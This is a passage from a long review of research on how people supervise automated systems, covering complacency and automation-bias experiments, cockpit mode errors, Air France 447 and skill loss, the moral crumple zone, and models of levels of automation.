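In the best-known account of this work, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, however, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This makes boredom an unlikely explanation. The vigilance decrement in Mackworth's clock test appeared in people who had nothing else to do, whereas these volunteers missed failures because the steering and the fuel competed for their attention.

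Parasuraman and his colleagues borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People who repeatedly encounter a device that behaves the same way may form a fixed view of it early and stop questioning it. They have less chance to form such a view of a machine whose performance changes.

The experiment found no significant difference in monitoring between volunteers whose computer caught 14 malfunctions per block and those whose computer caught 9, though these subgroups were small. It therefore did not directly show that people monitor a more reliable machine less well, although it is often cited as evidence of this. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) later tested highly reliable systems and found that monitoring got worse as reliability increased.

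One reason is that silence from a reliable machine is good evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a gauge is faulty at a given moment, and that the computer never raises a false alarm. If the computer is silent, the chance of a fault falls to 2.6% if it catches half of all faults, and to 0.3% if it catches 94%, which leaves the person much less reason to look. People using a reliable machine also get fewer reminders that it can fail, and less practice at recognising a failure.

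### Taking over after a machine has made the decisions

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of dealing with a failure after a period of automatic control, even once a person has noticed it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Volunteers chose routes for a car with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make recommendations.

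The experiment had five conditions. Some people made every decision themselves. Others received recommendations from an expert system, approved its choice before it took effect, or could veto a choice that would otherwise go ahead. In the fifth condition, the system decided alone. The system then failed, and everyone had to continue without it.

People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. The loss of awareness depended on how much control they had kept, and was greatest under full automation. People under full automation could still report the basic facts in front of them, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the decision. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person watching a system choose a route can see the options without comparing them, as they would if they had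 to choose.

This is evidence for what Bainbridge and the Fitts report had argued from experience, that someone monitoring a task does not build up the same picture of events as someone doing it. But it comes from short sessions with a simple task, and the effect was a few extra seconds of decision time. Whether that delay matters depends on how quickly the situation is getting worse.

Returning to manual control doesn't always cause a measurable loss in performance either. In another experiment with the joystick, fuel and gauge tasks, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one task for ten minutes, then returned it to manual control for the next ten. They did this four times and found no significant decline after the return. Each group contained only six people, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. The volunteers also knew the handover was coming, and nothing had gone wrong. Resuming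 steering is easier than taking over a half-understood decision, because the person can see at once where the target is and doesn't first have to work out what the options mean.

### Missed events and wrong advice

Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, studied what happens when an automated aid gives people instructions. They distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not signal it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information.

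Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had such an aid with people who did not. Skitka's final report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. The flights included 100 of these map and gauge events in all.

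Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always correct.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of these students followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

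The students relied heavily on the aid, but on average they thought it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so blind faith in it does not explain their errors. However, students who thought it gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66.

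Nothing prompts a person to look before an omission error, so avoiding one requires regular checks even when everything seems normal. A wrong instruction, which can lead to a commission error, at least draws attention to the right gauge, though the person may still not look or may give the reading too little weight. A reminder to check each instruction could therefore prevent some commission errors, but it cannot appear when the aid gives no instruction.

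*Does automation bias decision-making?* reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) wrote that the results should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits. That is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aid helped:

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
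| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the difference between the other two. With the aid, people made about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If people handled its successes and failures at these rates, an aid would be worth having if it was right on more than about 80% of events. That threshold assumes that all events matter equally, but an airline might accept eleven fewer prompt responses to routine events to avoid missing one engine failure.

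The loss may also look larger than it was. Students without the aid were right on 99% of the twelve special events but only 82% of the others, although the events were of the same kinds. On the six unannounced events, the researchers counted any response, even the wrong button, as a sign that the student had noticed. This would make performance on those events look better than on the other 88. The comparison of missed events is unaffected, because the researchers scored both groups the same way.

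### Alarms that people ignore

People can also rely on a machine too little. Alarms are the usual case, and the reason is often arithmetic.

Suppose a fault is present in one case out of 1,000. An alarm sounds in 99% of the cases with a fault and in 5% of the cases without one. In 100,000 cases, there are 100 faults and 99,900 cases without a fault:

real alarms = 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alarms = 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

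share of alarms that are real = 99 / (99 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

The alarm hardly ever misses a fault, but when it sounds, the operator will find a real fault only about 2% of the time. For half the alarms to be real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. With the same sensor, that means raising the alarm threshold and missing more faults.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers alarms of different reliability while they worked on another task. Most volunteers' response rates roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were real. An operator who did the same with the alarm above, and could not tell real alarms from false ones, would respond to about 2% of the real ones.

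People sometimes disable alarms. In August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. A ground-based system could have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low, but the FAA had deliberately restricted it to stop nuisance alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed this restriction as a contributing factor, along with the crew's mistakes.

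A second source of information helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the alarm's. Suppose the operator checks a separate instrument that is as accurate as the alarm. It confirms about 98 of the 99 real alarms and 250 of the 4,995 false ones, so a confirmed alarm is real 28% of the time. If the alarm and the instrument use the same faulty sensor, the instrument adds nothing.

Ignoring alarms can therefore be a sensible response to a badly designed system, even if it ends in disaster. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki similarly argued that people who seem to monitor too little may be acting sensibly.

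### Can it be right to look so rarely?

Definitions of complacency differ. The US confidential reporting system for aviation incidents defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 people in a flight simulation, defined it as an inability to detect an automation malfunction. Under their definition, anyone who misses a failure is complacent, even if they were watching carefully.

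Moray and Inagaki objected to this inference in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may be poor design. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything, so the best strategy is to look most often where something is likely to happen and where missing it would have serious consequences. Someone who follows this strategy perfectly will rarely look at a reliable machine, and so will miss some of its failures.

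In the gauge experiment, each malfunction lasted ten seconds. A person who checked the gauges every ten seconds could catch every malfunction, while one who checked every 30 seconds would catch about a third, even with perfect attention each time.

Now suppose that each missed malfunction costs 20 points, and that each look costs 1 point because the steering gets worse in the meantime. Looking every ten seconds takes 60 looks in a ten-minute block and costs 60 points:

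- If the computer leaves 7 malfunctions to the person, watching saves 140 points, a net gain of 80.
- If the computer leaves 2, watching saves 40 points, a net loss of 20.

Looking half as often would halve both the points lost by looking and the points saved, so the second case would still be a net loss. The ideal monitor therefore watches the less reliable computer constantly and ignores the more reliable one, missing all of the reliable computer's failures without being complacent. These point values are invented, but the experiment gave its volunteers none, so nobody can say what the best strategy would have been.

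In a later paper, Moray used three terms for how people monitor. A complacent monitor looks less often than the best strategy requires and a sceptical one more often, while a "eutactic" monitor looks as often as it requires. A fair test for complacency therefore needs several things:

- The participants know, or have had time to learn, how often the machine fails and what a missed failure costs compared with neglecting another task.
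- The researcher uses these facts to work out how often an ideal monitor would look.
- The researcher records where people look, for example with an eye tracker or by making them press a key to reveal each reading.
- A person who looked at the right moment could have seen the failure.

People are complacent if they look less often than the standard requires. Missing a failure does not by itself show complacency, and catching one does not rule it out, because both depend partly on luck. A chapter in *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development* discusses a sampling model meant to identify complacency in people who have several tasks.

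The 1992 and 1993 experiments did not meet this standard. Parasuraman and colleagues counted detections but not how often the volunteers looked at the gauges. They told the volunteers to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also to catch anything the computer missed. Rarely looking at the gauges was a reasonable way to follow these instructions.

Even so, optimal sampling does not easily explain the results. All the volunteers had the same instructions, and those whose computer always missed seven malfunctions per block had much more reason to look than those whose computer missed two. Yet they did not detect a significantly larger share. They also did worse than the variable-reliability group, which had fewer malfunctions to catch on average. If the result holds despite the small groups, the volunteers were complacent in the sense that they did not adjust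 their attention to the real failure rate. Recording their eye movements would have provided better evidence.

The objection applies to Skitka's experiment too. A student who followed every instruction without checking would have been right about 94% of the time. We can't say how often the student should have checked the gauges without knowing how much each glance worsened steering. On the events where the aid failed, however, students without an aid steered about as well as those with one and missed almost nothing, which suggests that the extra checking would not have worsened steering much.

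### Parasuraman and Manzey's reply

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, reviewed this research in 2010 in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They accepted part of the objection. In their account, complacency involves monitoring an automatic system less often than some standard or optimal rate, with an observable effect on performance, so a missed failure is only part of the evidence for it.

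They argued that newer studies had supplied the rest. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. People had to open particular readings to verify a diagnosis, so the computer could record exactly what each person checked. The researchers compared this with the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis and found that people checked too little. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid had generally checked less than those who did not.

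The study addresses the complaint that nobody had measured monitoring directly. It is less useful for deciding how much monitoring is optimal, because it used a complete check as the standard. A partial check could be the best policy if an aid is nearly always right and checking takes time. The study shows clearly that people did not fully verify the advice, but whether they should have depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

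Parasuraman and Manzey mainly proposed that complacency and automation bias overlap, because attention is central to both. In their model, a person's general attitude to automation, the machine's reliability and consistency, and the workload all affect how much attention the person gives the machine. If the person checks less and nothing bad happens, the habit becomes stronger, but experiencing a failure weakens it. The model explains why people had trouble with the gauge task only when they had other work to do, and why a long record of success can lead to a dangerous lapse.

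Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automation failures. Some pilots later "remembered" seeing cues that would have confirmed what the automation indicated, though the cues had never appeared. Eye movements are an incomplete measure of attention, because a pilot might look at the right display without taking in what it shows.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that grouping such different processes under a label like "over-reliance" can misrepresent the causes and so lead to ineffective remedies. Training and new procedures are the usual response, but they do not address every cause. For example, telling people to trust the machine less will not help if they miss a fault because the display is confusing.

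### Training, accountability and a second person

Skitka and colleagues directly tested several remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on a similar flight task. All had an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. They told a third group about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

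None of these measures significantly changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Only the training affected commission errors:

| What the students learned | Average commission errors out of six | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the instructions | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| They must check the instructions | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| How people make both kinds of error | 2.59 | 1.72 |

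Explaining the errors reduced commission errors by about a third, or 0.75 standard deviations, compared with the usual training. This was a substantial effect for a short briefing, but the students still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions. The researchers tested them straight afterwards, so the result does not show whether the effect would last through months of ordinary work.

More surprisingly, the pairs did no better than people working alone. If one person misses 31% of unannounced events and a second person checks independently, both should miss only about 10% of them. Part of the reason may be that the second student also had a page of multiplication problems to solve, much as a co-pilot has other duties. People also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility, and both students had the same aid to rely on, so they were not independent checks on it.

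Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. This is only a correlation, which the researchers looked for after the experiment, and such pilots may simply be more careful people.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The students may have had more room to improve than working pilots, who are responsible for passengers every day. What people are accountable for also seems to matter, since someone accountable for something other than accuracy has little reason to check more.

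Letting people experience failures is more promising. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, half the participants saw the aid make some wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it could be wrong. The first group later checked significantly more of the relevant readings, but still not all of them. Simulator training can provide this experience without making the real machine less reliable, so it avoids Bainbridge's objection to adding artificial failures at work.

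Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried something close to her suggestion of regular manual practice. They had some people do the gauge task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and this group detected more of the computer's later failures than people who supervised the computer throughout.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams as well as beginners. The first conclusion is fair only in the sense that no remedy eliminated the errors, since several reduced them. Most of the evidence comes from students who had used an unfamiliar aid for an hour or two. Later researchers tested doctors and officials on decisions from their own work.

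## Automation surprises and lost skills in the cockpit, 1988 to 2026

The volunteers in the complacency experiments supervised machines that failed. In the 1980s, airline pilots began to report that their new computers often did things the crew did not expect, even when working as the designers intended.

Most of these reports concerned the flight management system, which can fly a stored route from shortly after take-off to landing. Pilots type the route into a keyboard unit, or use a separate panel to set single targets such as a heading or an altitude. The system has many modes, which differ in their goals or in the controls used to reach them. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the system is in.

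### How a mode error happens

Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied these errors for NASA. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed just short of the runway at Bangalore in February 1990, killing 92 people:

1. The aircraft was approaching an altitude that the crew had selected. Within 200 feet of it, the automation switched by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off.
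2. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. At most other times, this would have set a new target without changing the mode.
3. During levelling-off, the same selection also engaged a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle, and the automation began to hold the chosen speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch.
4. Without power, the aircraft could keep its speed only by losing height quickly. Open descent also ignores any altitude limits that the crew have programmed.
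5. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was within 200 feet of the first altitude. If so, he had no reason to expect a new mode or to look for the small indication that the mode had changed.

A display can invite the same kind of error. On one aircraft, pilots used a single window to enter either a rate of descent or an angle of descent, and 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, or about 15,200 feet a minute, an angle of 2.5 degrees gives

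15,200 × tan(2.5°) ≈ 660 feet a minute.

A pilot who meant to set the angle but had the window in the other mode would descend almost four times as fast as intended. French investigators considered this kind of confusion one of the most likely explanations for the 1992 crash of another A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people.

Older machines changed mode only when someone switched them, so a person had to act to make a mode error. The flight management system can also change mode by itself when it reaches a target or protects the aircraft from an unsafe speed, so pilots can lose track of the mode without doing anything. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, describe this as a drawback of flexibility, because each additional mode gives the supervisor more to know and monitor.

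### What pilots failed to predict

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are less informative than the incidents the pilots described.

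In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, and the speed rose to the maximum limit.

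Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. If a pilot selected too steep a climb, for example, the system might abandon the selected rate to keep the airspeed from falling too low.

Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews in training for the 737-300 and used what they had learned to design an experiment. Twenty pilots each flew a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience of the aircraft and its automation, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the twenty had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse on less common situations:

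| Question or task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon the take-off at 40 knots? | 4 said at once that they would disconnect the automatic throttle |
| Which two main mode indications will appear during take-off? | 5 named both |
| At what height does the go-around mode become available? | 5 knew |
| How can you leave the automatic approach mode once it is following the landing beams? | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

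The first of these matters because, below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. The last could matter if a controller told the crew to turn away from another aircraft.

The experimenters also switched off the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its indications vanished from the pilots' display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. Pilots scanning for something unusual can easily overlook a missing indication.

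Experience helped with some of this. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target and forgot to engage a mode that would reach it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But several experienced pilots were surprised by how little they knew. One said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can work for years with a few familiar modes, so routine flights may never reveal the gaps in their knowledge.

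The experiment shows that people can operate a system competently for a long time without being able to predict what it will do in an unusual situation. It does not show how often pilots would mishandle real emergencies, because Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected to cause trouble and tested the abandoned take-off by asking about it. In a real one, a pilot with a hand on the throttle levers would feel them move, and two of the pilots said they would hold them back.

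Sarter and Woods blamed these problems on weak feedback from the displays, gaps in pilots' understanding, and training that taught recipes for standard tasks, rather than on anything inherent in the technology. Their proposed remedies included fewer and simpler modes. The surprises have continued. Barshi traces them from the late 1980s to the present and concludes that people still struggle with the supervisory role.

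### Norman's case for better feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that automation was being blamed for poor design. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), which the Royal Society published in 1990, compares a captain handing control to an autopilot with a captain handing it to a first officer. The autopilot would silently correct a growing imbalance, while a first officer flying by hand would probably remark that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the captain would start looking for the reason.

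Norman cited the Boeing 747 whose autopilot hid a loss of engine power in 1985. He also described a flight on which fuel was leaking from one wing while the autopilot compensated for the difference in weight. The second officer mentioned an odd fuel reading, so the captain looked around the cockpit and noticed that the autopilot was holding the control wheel to one side.

Norman added a case without automation to show that the problem did not depend on it. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer had said they were too low and received no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered. The captain was also president of the airline and had recently hired the first officer. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be incapacitated during the approach, and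 a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

If Norman is right, much of the out-of-the-loop problem is a design fault and engineers can reduce it. His own evidence suggests that reducing it is difficult. In the fuel leak, the turned control wheel had been in plain view. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel even though he had read the report of the incident. Displayed information is useful feedback only if it gets someone's attention at the right time.

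Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide such feedback in general. A programmer could easily add an alert for excessive correction or for a fuel leak, but the next fault would be different, and alerts for everything would irritate pilots like a "back-seat driver". He thought automation was capable enough to take over the work but not to communicate with pilots about it, so it should become either less intelligent or more so.

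Even good feedback would not restore skills that pilots had lost through lack of practice, or give them more time to respond. In a later essay about automated cars, Norman summed up his 1990 article as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. Complacency is closer to a limit of supervision itself than poor feedback is, because a better display does not help a supervisor who is not looking at it.

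### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Searchers found the wreck on the Atlantic seabed almost two years later and recovered both flight recorders. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, the aircraft was cruising normally at 35,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit for his rest at about two in the morning.

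He left two copilots at the controls. The one in the right-hand seat, who was flying, had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one in the left-hand seat had 6,547. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the latest training season.

About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers received inconsistent airspeeds, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched from "normal law", which prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which does not. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

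| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying took the controls and raised the nose. The stall warning sounded briefly, twice. |
| 11 s | The other copilot said that they had lost the speeds. |
| 31 s | The speed on the left-hand display became correct again. |
| 46 s | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept raising the nose. |
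| 1 min 32 s | The other copilot took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returned. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hit the sea. |

In the first half-minute, the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, and the other copilot turned back to the failed instruments. He switched the right-hand display to another source, but the original source was about to recover, so the switch unintentionally prolonged the wrong reading.

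When the captain entered the cockpit, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The angle of attack soon exceeded 40 degrees. The measured speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. This must have made the situation harder to understand, and none of the three pilots ever mentioned a stall.

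The crew had four and a half minutes before impact, but much less time to save the aircraft. Within the first minute, it left the range of speeds and heights in which it could keep flying. According to the BEA, by about two minutes only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation might have recovered. The actual crew had noticed the disconnection at once and had working controls but, like the operators at Three Mile Island, did not understand what was happening.

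### What the investigators found and what others concluded

The recorders show what the pilots did and said but not what they believed, so the BEA offers several possible reasons why the pilot flying kept raising the nose. He may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he said he had the impression they had "speed" and he tried to extend the speed brakes. He may not have taken in the stall warning, because an altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Or he may have believed that an Airbus could not stall, without fully realising that the protection had gone.

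The BEA also thinks that the flight director, which shows where to point the nose, probably influenced the pilot flying. Its bars had disappeared and came back four seconds before the continuous stall warning. By then the flight director was in a mode that commanded a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and neither copilot called out the mode. If the pilot flying followed the bars because he believed they would hold the cruising altitude, he made a mode error of the kind Sarter and Woods had described. The procedure for unreliable airspeed included switching the flight director off.

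*The Final Chapter*, a report in *Flying* magazine, attributed almost all of the events behind the crash to the crew's training and expectations. That fairly describes much of what led to the crash, but the BEA's 41 safety recommendations also covered certification, cockpit design and airline oversight. For example, the BEA asked regulators to consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack.

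The BEA found poor manual handling and a weak grasp of how aircraft behave at high altitude. Other commentators have treated the crash as proof that autopilots had eroded the crew's flying skills. But the BEA had no measurement of the copilots' earlier ability, so it could not show whether they had lost these skills or never fully learned them. Their jobs gave them little practice in flying by hand. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings.

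### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators who mostly monitored would lose both their manual skill and their working knowledge. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested for each loss separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with full automation, then by hand with guidance from the flight director, and then by hand without it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they recorded the share of tasks in which a pilot made at least one significant error, such as a large deviation in speed, altitude or course.

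The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that one weak point was keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of where the aircraft was is "flat-out intellectual work".

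Bainbridge seems to have been right about the loss of knowledge but too pessimistic about the loss of manual skill, at least for pilots who had once learned to fly manually very well. The evidence is limited because Casner and colleagues tested a small group once rather than following their skills over time. They also found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the mental tasks. This could mean that active monitoring preserves cognitive skills, or that some pilots are more attentive than others.

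Regulators have acted on both kinds of skill. In 2013, the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. That year it also adopted a rule requiring US airlines, from March 2019, to train pilots in full stalls, manual flight without reliable airspeed, and manually flown departures and arrivals. In 2016, the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA still had no adequate way to check how well pilots monitored automation or how often they flew by hand. The FAA's November 2022 guidance on managing the flight path advises airlines to adopt policies for manual flying and to train pilots in monitoring, but it is not binding.

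Casner's results suggest that the type of practice matters. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot but follows the flight director mainly practises manual control, the skill that lasted best. To practise the thinking, the pilot must also switch off the guidance, which is easier to do safely in a simulator than on a busy approach.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish asked who takes the blame when people and machines share control and something goes wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system the nearest human may absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. *Perspectives on Human Error* had already described a similar pattern, in which the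 people responsible for a failed system tend to blame erratic individuals and insist that the system otherwise worked as designed.

Elish relied largely on news coverage for two of her main cases, Three Mile Island and Air France 447. The official inquiries only partly fit her idea. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island blamed the control room and the industry as well as the operators. The BEA's summary of Air France 447 lists six events that led to the crash, five of which concern the crew. But the BEA does not assign blame, and it addressed its recommendations to aviation authorities.

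French prosecutors brought Air France and Airbus to trial for involuntary manslaughter. A Paris court acquitted both in 2023, finding that both had been negligent but that their negligence had no certain causal link to the deaths. The case went to appeal.

These people also arguably had more control than Elish's concept implies. The Air France copilots could have saved the aircraft by lowering the nose in the first minute, and the operators at Three Mile Island could have left the emergency pumps running. They had the physical means to intervene but misunderstood the situation, which the displays had made harder to understand. Elish's concept is a good warning against judging people only by the controls within their reach, but it describes less convincingly where the blame finally settled in these two cases. It fits the later prosecution of a test-car driver better.

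### Aviation's safety record

Flying has become far safer over the decades in which pilots turned into supervisors. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one for every 7.9 million in 2008–2017, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about a thirty-ninth of the risk in the first period. Individual years can still be bad, as in 2025, when a collision over Washington killed 67 people and an Air India crash killed 260.

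Automation is only one of many causes of the improvement in safety, but the record rules out the view that people are generally incapable of supervising automation. If they were, millions of automated flights a year could hardly end so well. Airline pilots do have unusual advantages as supervisors, however. They are selected and regularly tested, they work in pairs, and in cruise they usually have some time to react.

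Those advantages do not make up for every design flaw. In 2018 and 2019, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX responded to a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had left the function out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew could not have known what was moving their controls.

Accident rates also leave out most of the times crews dealt with a problem. The BEA studied earlier flights on which other A330s and A340s lost their speed readings in cruise. Many of those crews also doubted the stall warning, and they landed safely.

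## Levels of automation and their critics, 1983 to 2026

By the late 1990s, researchers had written a great deal about what goes wrong when people supervise machines, but designers had little guidance on how much of a task to automate. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of 1978 set out the options for automating a single decision, but it had no separate category for machines that collect or interpret information and leave the decision to a person.

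### Four stages, each with its own level

To fill this gap, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages:

- Information acquisition is collecting and filtering data.
- Information analysis is combining the data into an assessment or a prediction.
- Decision and action selection is choosing what to do.
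- Action implementation is doing it.

Each stage of a task has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Later researchers used "degree of automation" to describe both how much of the task the machine performs and which stages it performs.

The collision-avoidance system on airliners, known as TCAS, is a good example. It works independently of air traffic control. It queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how long it will be until they are closest:

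time left = distance / closing speed.

Two aircraft that are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots would meet in 36 seconds. When between 15 and 35 seconds remain, depending on the altitude, the system tells the pilots how to avoid the other aircraft, usually by climbing or descending. If both aircraft have the equipment, the two systems coordinate to give opposite instructions.

| Stage | What the system does | What the pilots do | Level |
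|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Finds nearby aircraft and their altitudes | Look outside, if there is anything to see | High |
| Analysis | Predicts which aircraft will come too close | Read the traffic display | High |
| Decision | Selects a manoeuvre | Follow it unless they judge it unsafe | Fairly high |
| Implementation | Nothing, on most aircraft | Fly the manoeuvre | Low |

On some newer aircraft, the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre. To decide whether it should, a designer using the model first asks how the change would affect the pilots' workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. The designer adjusts the proposal, then considers secondary criteria, such as the reliability of the automation and the cost of a wrong action, and adjusts it again.

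An autopilot would react faster than a startled pilot and leave the crew less to do in a tense half-minute. But the crew would get less practice, and an unnecessary manoeuvre could be dangerous. Parasuraman and colleagues were more willing to automate the first two stages heavily than to let machines make risky decisions. Their model gives designers a good list of questions but no way to weigh the answers. Two teams could agree on every effect and still choose different levels of automation because one cared more about workload and the other about skill.

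### Moving tasks back to the person

*What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected problems to designers fixing its type and level in advance. Adaptive automation changes them during the work. A system might let the pilot steer during a quiet cruise, to keep them involved, and take over in an emergency. It could respond to an event such as an engine failure, a drop in the person's performance, or physical signs of overload, such as changes in heart rate. If the person decides when to switch, researchers usually call the system "adaptable" instead.

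The best argument for adaptive automation is the earlier finding that ten minutes of manual work made people better at monitoring afterwards. But an adaptive system also changes what it measures. Suppose it scores workload from 0 to 100, gives the pilot the steering below 50 and takes it back above 50. If the pilot's other work scores 40 and steering adds 20, handing over the steering raises the score to 60, taking it back lowers the score to 40, and the cycle repeats. Thresholds of 35 and 65 would stop this, but the pilot could then become more bored or more overloaded before the system responded.

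Each switch also gives the pilot something new to track. If the system can change who is steering without being asked, it can cause the same kind of confusion as the uncommanded mode changes that surprised Boeing 737 pilots.

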